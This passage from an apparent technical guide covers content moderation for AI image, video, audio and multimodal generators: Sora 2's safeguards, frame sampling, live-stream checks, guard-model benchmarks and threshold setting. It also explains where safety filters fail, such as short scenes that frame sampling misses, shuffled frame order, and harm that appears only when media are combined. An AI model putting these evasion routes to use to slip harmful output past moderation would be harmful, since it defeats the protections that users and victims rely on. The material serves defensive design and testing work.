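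Human review prevents more wrong reports than a more precise classifier does. In the invented example above, a company that automatically reported every flag would send 800 wrong reports with the old tool and 320 with the new one. A company whose reviewers checked each flag first would send very few with either tool. For that company, the new classifier would mainly reduce reviewers' work and their exposure to disturbing images.

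Even if review removes incorrect reports, investigators may receive more correct ones than they can handle. Hash matching can help by grouping copies of the same picture, so an investigator does not have to examine each one. More detailed reports would help investigators choose which cases to pursue first. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* says OpenAI wants reports to include users' prompts. OpenAI is also offering police a tool that searches long chat logs for connections and builds timelines, with links to the original material so investigators can check its findings.

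ROOST argues that too few companies report, since a small group sends the overwhelming majority of reports and thousands of registered providers send few or none. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more companies looking rather than more abuse, so report totals should not be treated as a measure of abuse. The concern about workload remains, however, because investigators have to read the additional reports whatever caused the increase.

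OpenAI's signal for AI-generated images could help investigators find children who need rescue, but it would be dangerous to give every generated image the lowest priority. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains that some of this material shows entirely synthetic people, while some consists of altered photographs of real children. AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM, so even a low false positive rate could mean that many photographs of real abuse are labeled synthetic. Companies should include the signal in a report as one piece of evidence and never use it as a reason not to report.

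## Filtering video and live streams

The three checkpoints for images also apply to generated video, but video is harder to check. A clip has hundreds of frames, and harm may appear in only a few of them or depend on their order. Many clips also have a soundtrack to check. A moving, speaking likeness of a real person can also be more convincing than a still picture.

### The safeguards of Sora 2

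OpenAI published unusually detailed information about the safeguards for Sora 2, its model for generating video with sound, but has since closed the service. It announced the closure in March 2026, when Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on April 26 (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*), and developer access ended on September 24 with no direct replacement (OpenAI, *Video generation with Sora*). The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring it back.

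OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after generation. Classifiers first examined the prompt and could block the request. After the model made a video, other software checked its frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. CSAM classifiers and a guard model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies could then block the video. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18, for uploads that seemed to show a minor, and for anything in Sora's public feed.

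OpenAI tested the filters by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, so the results measure only the filters.

| Category | Unsafe content blocked (recall) | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
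| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

Unlike the results for ChatGPT Images 2.0, these cover both missed unsafe content and wrongly blocked harmless content. The filters missed only 0.3% of unsafe self-harm content but wrongly blocked more harmless content in that category than in any other, as a low threshold would. For sexual content, both error rates were lower when the video used a real person's likeness. A different threshold alone would not usually lower both. OpenAI's additional classifiers for videos of real people may have helped, or the test videos may have been easier to judge.

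OpenAI did not publish how many videos were in each category or how many frames it checked per video, so outsiders cannot estimate how brief a scene must be for the filters to miss it.

### Consent for likenesses

Like a picture, a video does not show whether the person in it agreed to appear, so OpenAI asked for consent before Sora generated one. Users could record their own appearance and voice as a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character", and choose who could use it. They could withdraw permission at any time, and they could see and delete every video that included their character, including other users' drafts. They could also turn on a setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

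At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not consented in this way and restricted uploads of realistic photos of people. It later relaxed the upload restriction. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photos of family and friends after declaring that they had consent from everyone shown.

A declaration is weaker evidence of consent than a recording made by the person concerned, so OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to characters, and still stricter ones if a photo showed someone who looked young. Other services should also allow users to do less with a likeness when the evidence of consent is weaker. Withdrawing consent can stop new videos but cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

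### How many frames to check

Checking every frame takes a lot of computation, so many services check a sample. Suppose a forbidden scene lasts half a second and a perfect detector examines one frame every 2 seconds. The detector catches the scene only if one of those frames falls within it:

0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%

It therefore misses the scene 75% of the time. A more accurate detector would not help, because the detector never receives the relevant frames.

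Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, give a more general rule. If a service checks k of a video's N frames, its chance of catching a scene that lasts d frames is at most:

k × d ÷ N

A 10-second video at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, and a half-second scene takes up 12 of them. Checking five frames gives at most a 25% chance of catching that scene. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a video-editing model, suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end. If that means three frames, the chance is at most 15%.

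As in long conversations, more checks create more opportunities for false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a video after checking 60 frames is:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

The table shows the trade-off for a 30-second video, again assuming that the detector never misses a forbidden frame it examines.

| Time between checked frames | Frames checked | Half-second scenes missed | Harmless videos wrongly flagged |
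|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 75% | 1.5% |
| 1 second | 30 | 50% | 3.0% |
| Half a second | 60 | 0% | 5.8% |

The last column probably overstates the problem, because neighbouring frames look alike. A detector that wrongly flags a toy gun in one frame will often flag it in the next, so false positives are concentrated in fewer videos. A company should measure false positives per video instead of calculating them from the rate per frame. It can also have a guard model examine the seconds around a flagged frame, which would prevent many wrongful blocks.

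Another approach is to choose frames according to what happens in the video. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a guard model that divides a video into events and takes one frame from each. A brief scene gets its own frame if the model recognises it as a separate event. The model also discards visual information that has little to do with the policy. Removing up to 90% of this information lowered its performance by less than 1%.

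The developers trained SafeWatch on a new dataset of 2 million real and generated videos. AI models labelled the videos, and people checked samples of the labels. On generated videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.0% accuracy across six categories of harm, compared with 44.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading general model at the time. For harassment and bullying, SafeWatch's accuracy was only 53.3%.

### When the order of frames matters

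A filter that scores each video frame separately and acts on the highest score gives the same result whatever order the frames are in. For example, it can't distinguish a video of a person climbing over the railing of a high bridge from the same video played backwards, which shows the person returning to safety.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that any filter that ignores frame order must accept a harmful video if it accepts a harmless shuffled version of it. They then showed 110 participants AI-generated clips that had passed a check of 8 of their 97 frames. The participants would have blocked 70.6% of these clips, but only 16.0% of the versions with shuffled frames.

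Checking all 97 frames would have caught only about a third of the clips, those with an unsafe frame that the sample had missed. In the rest, every frame passed. A better image classifier might have flagged some of those frames, but a more capable vision-language model also missed most of these clips.

A model that receives the whole video may still ignore the order of the frames. When the researchers shuffled the frames, the video model X-CLIP gave almost the same scores. A detector designed to consider order did better. It would score a harmful clip higher than a shuffled one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but that is still too unreliable for automatic blocking. Builders can run the same shuffling test on their own filters. If the scores barely change, the filter is probably scoring the video as a collection of pictures.

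### Moderating a live stream

Some newer generators show a video while they are still making it, which lets users change the scene as they watch. The service then cannot check the finished video before anyone sees it. McDowell describes the system that Runway designed and tested for this in September 2026:

1. Fast classifiers check the prompt and any uploads.
2. If these pass, the model begins the stream, and the service sends frames to a guard model.
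3. If the guard model finds forbidden content, the service halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the video, the service checks it again as a whole.

Runway uses CoPE-B, a guard model from the company Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each calculation, so it runs almost as fast as a much smaller model. A check takes less than half a second on average.

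Viewers can still see forbidden content briefly. In Runway's tests, the first check stopped most of the worst material, but borderline prompts sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. Runway expects such glimpses to last less than a second. Their length depends on more than the speed of the guard model:

exposure = wait for the next checked frame + time to check it + time to stop the stream

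If the service sent a frame for checking every quarter of a second and stopped the stream immediately after a half-second check flagged one, a viewer could see up to 0.75 seconds of forbidden video, or 18 frames at 24 frames per second. Runway has not published how often it sends frames. Its half-second figure is an average, so some checks take longer.

The final check can stop a user from downloading or sharing a harmful video, but it can't undo what the user has already seen. As with streamed text, a service could delay the display so that most checks finish first. A delay of about one second may be acceptable when users are mostly watching, but not when they are controlling a game.

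### Measuring what viewers see

How much of a harmful stream the viewer sees before a filter detects it matters more than whether the filter eventually does. Cao, Ding and colleagues therefore counted the harmful frames that reached the viewer. Their generator released each video in seven segments totalling 81 frames, or about 5 seconds.

They compared checks on individual frames with a model that examines each segment as a video. They also tested a cascade in which a small classifier, similar to the probes used for text, selects segments for the video model to examine.

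| Method | Average harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image check, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 |
| Image check, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every segment | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Video model on random segments | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Cascade with the video model | 2.35 | 5.3 |

The cascade let through about 1.4 more harmful frames than checking every segment, but its video model examined only a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video. The comparison with random segments shows that this reduction depends on choosing the right segments. Replacing the video model in the cascade with an image check increased exposure to 8.26 frames, which is further evidence that a filter should examine frames together.

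The automatic system that labelled frames as harmful included the video model the researchers were testing, which could have favoured that model. To check, they asked 50 people to judge 790 segments. In the 70 complete streams that people had labelled, the unfiltered generator showed 48.6 harmful frames, the cascade let through 3.1, and running the video model on every segment let through 1.2. This ranking matched the one from the automatic labels. All the generators tested came from one family, and the cascade may work less well on others.

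The prompts in this comparison explicitly asked for harmful video, and a prompt filter alone would have prevented all of it. Live checks matter more when the prompt gives no warning. The researchers also wrote 130 harmless requests on risky subjects, and 23.8% of them produced video that the automatic system judged harmful. The system's false positive rate on ordinary videos was 2.7%, so false positives could explain only a small part of that result.

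On a wider set of requests that named no harm, the image check at 2 frames per second let through 2.08 harmful frames, compared with 3.26 for the cascade. Most of this harm was visible in a single frame, and the researchers had trained the cascade's classifier on more explicit requests. A company should therefore test a live filter on requests from ordinary users as well as on obvious violations.

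Services that let users change the scene should check every new instruction. In streams where the request became unsafe partway through, the cascade reduced exposure from 10.93 frames to only 6.63, while running the video model on every segment reduced it to 1.48. The small classifier reacted too slowly because the generator's internal state still reflected the harmless opening. For interactive services, running the video model on every segment may be worth the extra computation.

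### Requests that combine several media

Many video generators accept images, audio and video as well as text. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao et al., 2026) tests how well guard models judge such requests. Its benchmark contains 11,024 harmful requests and covers all 11 combinations of two or more of these media. In 1,450 requests, the inputs are harmful only when combined. Another 7,224 mix harmful and harmless inputs, and in the remaining 2,350 every input is harmful.

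The researchers sent the requests to four generators, two of which could not handle every combination, and three experts judged each result. LTX-2, an open model, produced the intended harmful content for 91.7% of requests, compared with 34.0% for Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards.

The researchers also tested guard models on the requests themselves. The table shows six of the nine.

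| Guard model | Media it reads | Requests skipped | Recall on the rest | Recall on all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 4,325 | 58.5% | 35.5% |
| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | Text, images | 1,300 | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| SingGuard | Text, images | 1,300 | 67.5% | 59.6% |
| SafeWatch | Video, with any text | 5,524 | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All four | 0 | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| PerceptGuard | All four | 0 | 86.1% | 86.1% |

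The text-only model skipped every request without text, and when a request combined text and video, it checked only the text. The image models had a similar gap. SingGuard caught 96.3% of harmful requests that combined text and images but only 64.3% of those that combined text and video, and it skipped requests that contained only audio and video. A service should treat a skipped request as unchecked and send it to another filter.

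SafeWatch's result is partly due to the design of the test. In many requests the video was the harmless part, and SafeWatch could not process the audio. But it also did poorly on XD-Violence, an established set of violent videos, with an F1 of 63.0% compared with 95.1% for GuardReasoner-Omni. SafeWatch's developers had reported 93.8% accuracy on the same set. F1 and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough that builders should test SafeWatch on their own videos before relying on it.

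A filter that reads every input in a request can still miss a harmful one. In a test of 100 requests, each with one harmful input, GuardReasoner-Omni's recall fell from 73% to 56% as researchers raised the number of harmless inputs from one to three and left the harmful input unchanged. A service can reduce this problem by checking each input separately, then all of them together. The combined check is still needed because separate checks cannot find harm that comes only from the combination.

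PerceptGuard had the highest recall, but it was built by the same team as the benchmark and trained to recognise the same kinds of combined risk. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.5% of 550 harmless combinations, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. Even at the lower rate, a filter would block about one harmless request in 12, so either model would work better as the first stage of a cascade than as the final decision-maker.

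Checking the finished video can catch some of what these guard models miss, but automated checks also miss harm. The experts judged 75.6% of the 32,592 generated videos harmful, while a majority vote of three AI models judged 49.0% harmful. The AI models missed some harmful writing and symbols in the frames, as well as harm that came from combining picture and sound. The experts had a description of what each request was meant to produce, which may have made the harm easier for them to recognise.

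## Filtering speech, music and mixed media

Most services that handle speech transcribe it with speech recognition software, then run a text filter on the transcript. This lets a company reuse its text policy and filters. OpenAI checked Sora 2's soundtracks this way. A text-to-speech tool can skip transcription for its prompts because the user has already typed the words.

Builders often have to connect transcription and text filtering themselves because common tools still have gaps. OpenAI's moderation tool still did not classify audio in late November 2026, and Microsoft still excluded Whisper from Azure's filter as of April. If an app transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to a chat model on Azure, the chat model's filter can check it. But if the app only stores or displays the transcript, it goes unchecked unless the builder sends it to a text filter.

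### When transcription hides a threat

In a hypothetical example, a user tells a voice assistant, "If he's there tomorrow, I'm going to kill him." Background traffic noise causes the software to transcribe "kill him" as "call him", so the text filter lets the threat through.

The usual measure of transcription quality would barely register this mistake:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

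If the user spoke 200 words and the software got the rest right, the error rate is 0.5%, which looks excellent.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured how much such errors matter. They turned 100 harmless spoken dialogues into 24,000 versions, each with one unsafe turn at one of five severity levels. Language models then scored the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. For each level, the researchers calculated how far the average score fell below that of the harmless originals, and they used the smallest drop as the measure of sensitivity.

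A LLaMA model that read exact transcripts had a sensitivity of 0.457. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from a large version of Whisper, although Whisper's error rate on the unsafe turns was under 2%. With a smaller version of Whisper, which had an error rate of more than 5%, sensitivity was almost the same, at 0.288. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to safety. A turn is usually unsafe because of a few words, and the filter fails if the software gets those words wrong. The speech in this test was synthetic, so the results may not apply to callers who mumble or interrupt each other.

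The words a filter needs to catch may also be harder to transcribe than others. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, An, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a word error rate of 17.5% overall but 30% on the words that marked a sentence as hate speech. A company should test its transcription software on the words its policy depends on, in noisy recordings and in the accents of its users.

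The text filter can also be trained to handle transcription errors. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) converted training text into speech and back again, so that the filter learned from imperfect transcripts. Its average accuracy on spoken content rose from 91.7% to 94.8%.

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reports that correcting transcripts by hand improved text classifiers overall, but they still wrongly flagged harmless mentions of social groups about as often as before. This suggests that the bias lies in the classifier.

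### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript omits information that can decide whether a recording breaks the rules.

| What is lost | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Tone | "Lovely house you have", spoken as a threat |
| The speaker's identity or age | A false election announcement in a president's voice |
| Sounds other than speech | A scream behind a calm voice |

Classifiers that judge sound directly can be much smaller and faster than systems that transcribe it first, according to *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024). Speed matters in live conversation, and *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) estimates that transcribing and then filtering delays a voice assistant's reply by about a quarter to a third of a second. Researchers have also begun to build training data for tone. One example is *ToxicTone* (2025), a collection of Mandarin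 speech labeled for the presence and source of toxicity.

Classifiers that work directly on audio have often been worse at judging the words than systems that transcribe the speech first. On 300 human recordings, An and colleagues' best transcript-based system classified 77% correctly, compared with 71% for their direct classifier, though the direct classifier was better at locating the hateful part of a recording. *Seamless* (2023), which introduced the speech toxicity dataset MuTox, also reported higher recall when software transcribed the speech first. Giving a model both the audio and the transcript does not reliably help either. In tests by Ivry and Watanabe, it made one model better at ranking dialogues by severity but hardly better at detecting unsafe ones.

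A service can get around this by using separate filters for words and sound. In AudioGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built, one filter reads a transcript while another scores the recording for cues such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice or gunfire. Written rules then combine the scores. For example:

block if child's voice ≥ 0.5 and sexual content ≥ 0.5

A rule against sexual speech in a child's voice needs two filters, one that detects children's voices and one that detects sexual speech, because a child's voice is harmless on its own and a service for adults may allow sexual speech. Staff can change the rule without retraining either filter.

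On speech in which both the voice and the words mattered, AudioGuard judged both correctly in 83.2% of cases and Google's Gemini 3 did so in 35.7%. AudioGuard and Gemini judged the words almost equally well (93.6% and 93.4%), so nearly all of the difference came from recognising the speaker. The test required models to name the celebrity whose voice they heard, and a general model that avoids identifying people would do badly for that reason alone.

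These figures need independent confirmation because the same team built the filter and the test. Some of them also conflict. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard reportedly judged the sound correctly 79% of the time but both the sound and the words correctly 89% of the time, which is impossible. The text filter learned only from English examples, and its F1 was 0.86 in English but 0.56 in Hindi.

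### Protecting people from voice cloning

Voice cloning tools use a recording of a person's voice to generate new speech in that voice. A service can check for consent before making the clone, compare the recording with a list of blocked voices, and check the generated speech.

To prove consent, the person whose voice would be cloned can read aloud a sentence that the service has just chosen at random. Transcription software checks the words, and a second model checks that the voice matches the recording the user wants to clone. An old interview won't work as proof because it is unlikely to contain the chosen sentence. Some legitimate users can't make such a recording, such as people who have lost their voice to illness and want to restore it from old recordings. Staff would have to verify those cases by other means.

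Software compares voices by converting each recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker. If a and b are the lists for two recordings, a common measure is:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result approaches 1 as the voices become more alike, and the service treats anything above a threshold as a match.

The same comparison can enforce a list of blocked voices, such as those of political leaders. AudioGuard's sound filter has labels for more than 6,000 public figures, and Kang and colleagues suggest using it alone to screen recordings before cloning. A long list creates many chances for a false match, however. Suppose that an ordinary person's voice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one entry, and that the errors are independent. With 6,000 entries, the chance of at least one false match is:

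1 − 0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%

About one customer in 17 would then have trouble cloning their own voice. The service could raise the threshold, but it would miss more imitations. It would be better to let customers clear a match by proving consent. The list does not protect a private person whose former partner clones their voice, so it cannot replace the consent check.

Checking the output is easier, because the service only has to compare the speech with one authorised voice. OpenAI did this in 2024, when it gave its GPT-4o model the ability to speak. The model was supposed to use only preset voices recorded with actors, but in testing it occasionally began imitating the user. A classifier therefore compared the voice with the chosen preset as the model spoke, and stopped the output if they did not match. A cloning service can use the same method to confirm that a finished recording matches the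 voice of the person who gave consent.

### Checking music

Music generators need two further checks, for imitations of named artists and for copies of protected recordings.

A service can search prompts for artists' names, but a simple blocklist that includes "Prince" would also stop a request for a lullaby about a prince. A guard model can use the context to tell whether the user means the singer. It can also recognise a description that identifies an artist without naming them, although the policy must then specify how much resemblance is too much. Musicians have always borrowed styles, so a rule against any resemblance would block a lot of ordinary music. A narrower rule against copying a recognisable singing voice is easier to enforce, because software can isolate the vocals and compare them with a reference recording.

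To find copied recordings, services can use audio fingerprinting, the method behind apps that identify a song playing in a café. A typical system works as follows:

1. Software measures how strong each pitch is at each moment.
2. It keeps only the strongest points, which tend to survive compression and background noise.
3. It records pairs of these points, with their pitches and the time between them, as short codes.
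4. It looks for the same codes in a database. Many matches in the same order and with the same spacing indicate the same recording.

Audio fingerprinting, like hash matching for images, finds copies but not new works, so it is most useful when a user uploads a song for the generator to extend or remix. A new performance of the same tune has a different fingerprint. Software that compares melodies could catch it, but would also flag unrelated songs that share a common pattern of notes.

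Lyrics need to be checked as text. Azure's optional filter for known text covers song lyrics, so a builder could run it on the words before generating the song. Neither AudioGuard's test set nor the larger benchmark described below has a category for copied music, so a company that offers a music generator will have to build its own test for it.

### Guard models for all four media

A single guard model that accepts text, images, video and audio could replace several separate filters and detect harm that depends on more than one medium. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) each present an open model of this kind. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts all four media, and released versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

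OmniGuard's developers collected more than 210,000 examples that already had safety labels. They gave each example and its correct label to a larger model, which wrote an explanation of the label. They then trained OmniGuard to produce a verdict, the categories violated and an explanation.

GuardReasoner-Omni used 181,000 training examples. A second model checked each explanation for gaps and errors, and the first model revised the faulty ones. After the initial training, the developers trained the guard model further on examples it had answered inconsistently over eight attempts. They rewarded correct verdicts and penalised long explanations only when the verdict was right. This cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 without reducing accuracy, which makes the filter faster.

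The table shows F1 scores for the larger versions in each team's own tests.

| Medium | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Images | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Video | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| Audio | 65.8% | 86.0% |
| MuTox speech only | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the teams used different test sets. For example, GuardReasoner-Omni's image score depends heavily on one large set of paired images and text, on which it scored 99.6% after training on other examples from the same source. Its weighted average on the three image-only sets was about 78%.

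Audio scores also vary widely between test sets. OmniGuard scored 87.8% on written prompts that software had read aloud, but only 43.7% on MuTox. GuardReasoner-Omni scored almost 100% on two of its five audio sets and 45.4% on MuTox. Both teams had trained their models on MuTox examples, so unfamiliar material does not explain the low scores. A model that understands a clearly spoken prompt may still misjudge abusive speech.

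### Harmless parts that are harmful together

OmniGuard's developers give the example of a photo of a person standing on a rooftop with the message "I want to fly". Together, the photo and message may indicate that someone is thinking of suicide. Separate text and image filters would probably pass both, because the photo alone could be from a holiday and the words alone could be from a child who dreams of being a pilot.

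*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on combinations of media as part of a benchmark of about 184,000 examples. On average, the models caught only 39% of cases in which harmless text and a harmless image were harmful together. The results for the two guard models differed greatly.

| Test | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful combinations of text and image caught | 8% | 73% |
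| Harmless image questions passed | 97% | 79% |
| Harmless voice queries passed | 98% | 63% |
| Harmless video questions passed | 95% | 53% |
| Unsafe videos without other media caught | 26% | 8% |

GuardReasoner-Omni caught far more of the harmful combinations. It also flagged 21% of harmless image questions, so its general tendency to flag inputs explains part of this, but not all. Its false positives would make it unusable as the only filter in a voice app. Out of 10,000 harmless voice queries like those in the test, it would flag 3,700, compared with 200 for OmniGuard. Its results in the tests by Jiang and colleagues suggested using it as the first stage of a cascade, but at these rates the second stage would have to recheck many harmless queries.

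Video was the weakest medium for most of the models. When each medium was sent alone, the models caught an average of 42% of unsafe videos, compared with 86% to 90% for text, images or audio. GuardReasoner-Omni caught only 8%, although it caught every unsafe request in another video set that its developers had drawn on for training. A high score on familiar videos is therefore a poor guide to how a guard model will handle new ones.

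General models did well without special training as filters. MiMo-V2.5 had the best overall score, 91.9 out of 100, compared with 86.0 for OmniGuard. But MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, so running it on every request would cost far more than using a guard model with 7 billion.

In a test that any builder can easily repeat, Wang and colleagues also replaced unsafe content with blank images, blank video, silence or meaningless text, which a filter should allow. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged almost none of it. MultiGuard, another guard model for several media, flagged 84% of the silent audio examples, so its high recall on unsafe audio is not evidence that it can recognise unsafe content.

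## Setting thresholds and testing the filter

Because dangerous conversations are so rare, nearly everything a filter flags can be harmless even if its error rates are very low. A company has to allow for this when it chooses a threshold, and it needs realistic tests to measure the filter's error rates.

### Precision when violations are rare

Let N be the number of conversations, b the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The filter produces:

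correct flags = N × b × r

wrong flags = N × (1 − b) × f

Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 1 out of 100,000 the user is planning to hurt someone. That makes 100 dangerous conversations a day. A filter with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Precision is 90 ÷ 10,090, or about 0.9%, so reviewers would read about 111 harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

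Higher recall would hardly improve precision. A filter that caught all 100 dangerous conversations would still have a precision of only 1%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.8%.

A second check on the flagged conversations helps much more, which is one reason services use a cascade. Suppose the second stage catches 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

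| | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 85.5 | about 100 | 46% |

Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, but the cascade misses 14 or 15 of the 100 dangerous conversations.

The calculation assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, but if the first stage wrongly flags a crime writer's dialogue, the second is more likely to flag it wrongly than it would other text. If the second stage wrongly flagged 5% rather than 1% of the harmless conversations it received, precision would fall to about 15%.

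Shared mistakes improve recall, however. If the first stage missed every dangerous conversation that the second stage cannot recognise, the cascade would miss 10 instead of 14 or 15. A company with a cascade should measure the second stage on conversations that the first stage has flagged, since its error rates on ordinary traffic may be quite different.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let W be the harm done by acting on a harmless item, and M the harm that acting on a violating item would prevent. If an item has a probability p of being a violation, acting does more good than harm when:

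p × M > (1 − p) × W

This is the same as:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

The classifier's score usually differs from p. In the example above, a conversation could score 0.9 and still have only a 1% chance of being dangerous. To estimate p, staff can sample items at each score from the service's own traffic and calculate what fraction are violations.

When an image generator wrongly blocks a picture, the user usually has to change the prompt or go without. If the company considers a missed gory picture ten times as harmful as a wrong block, it should block any picture with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of breaking the rule. In a tool for surgeons, a wrong block might be the more harmful mistake, because surgeons need pictures of wounds and are unlikely to be upset by them.

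The same formula can set a strangely low threshold for calling the police. If preventing an attack is worth a hundred wrong calls, the company should call whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. Most of those calls would be about innocent people, and armed officers could come to someone's door because of a short story they wrote. The formula also treats the harm from each wrong call as fixed, but many poor reports would make police slower to act on good ones.

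More importantly, the formula compares calling the police only with doing nothing, but the company can also have someone read the conversation. If it called the police about everyone flagged by both stages in the example, it would report about 100 innocent people a day. At 15 minutes per conversation, staff could read all the flagged conversations in about 46 hours of work and avoid most of those reports. The software's threshold should therefore be low enough to send doubtful cases to a reviewer, and the company should call the police only if what the reviewer finds meets a much higher standard. An image service cannot have people review every doubtful picture, and its mistakes are usually too minor to justify the expense.

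The number of reviewers sets another limit. The table shows three invented settings for the same service.

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 1,000 | 274 hours |
| Medium | 85 | 100 | 46 hours |
| High | 60 | 10 | 18 hours |

The company's 12 reviewers each read for six hours a day, for a total of 72 hours a day. At the medium setting, they can read every flagged conversation and find 85 dangerous ones. At the low setting, they can read only about a quarter of the flagged conversations, and will find about 25 dangerous ones if they read in random order. Lowering the threshold without hiring more reviewers could therefore make the service much less safe, unless reviewers start with the highest-scoring conversations.

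The table also shows what more staff would achieve. Moving from medium to low takes 228 more hours and finds ten more dangerous conversations, about 23 hours for each. Many companies would consider that worthwhile when a life might be at stake, but not to catch mild insults.

F1 is a poor basis for choosing a setting because it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. The best setting by F1 can also differ between prompts and answers. Zhu and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 76.4% on prompts at its strict setting and 84.3% at its loose one. On answers, the strict setting did better, with 78.5% against 76.1%. A company for which misses would be very harmful might reasonably use the strict setting for both.

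### Why public test scores are misleading

Developers usually report a guard model's performance on public test sets, which contain far more violations than live traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a guard model's results on 29,053 responses in 17 languages, of which 16.6% were unsafe. The model missed 360 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones, which implies a recall of about 93%, a false positive rate of 6% and a precision of 75%. If only 1% of responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 13%.

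The error rates will probably differ in live traffic. False positives may be less common there, because test sets often include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged such requests far more often than ordinary prompts. But a company cannot assume that this will offset the lower base rate of harmful requests.

There is stronger evidence that classifiers do worse on unfamiliar material. A classifier can learn to recognise the style of a dataset instead of the harm in it. For example, if all the attacks in its training data come from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another, it can score well by telling the collections apart.

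Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect in probes, using 18 datasets and four language models. The usual kind of test drew its training and test examples from the same datasets. For a harder test, Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested the probe on it. Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher on the usual test than on the harder one.

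Between 28% and 44% of the probes' most important features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

The drop can be much larger. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition team's report, describes a trained safety classifier that scored 0.834 on the team's validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test set. A simpler method, which checked whether the user's request was harmful and whether the model had refused it, scored 0.66 and came third.

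Some public test examples may also have been in a model's training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small guard model for Russian and English, describes an audit for this overlap and reports adjusted scores for its own model on the affected test sets. Buyers should ask whether a supplier has also checked for overlap and adjusted its scores.

Another difficulty is that lists of harmful prompts resemble one another more than they resemble what people type. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the prompts in the lists were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The lists may still resemble real attacks, but outsiders cannot easily check because no large collection of real attack traffic seems to be publicly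 available.

### Building a realistic test

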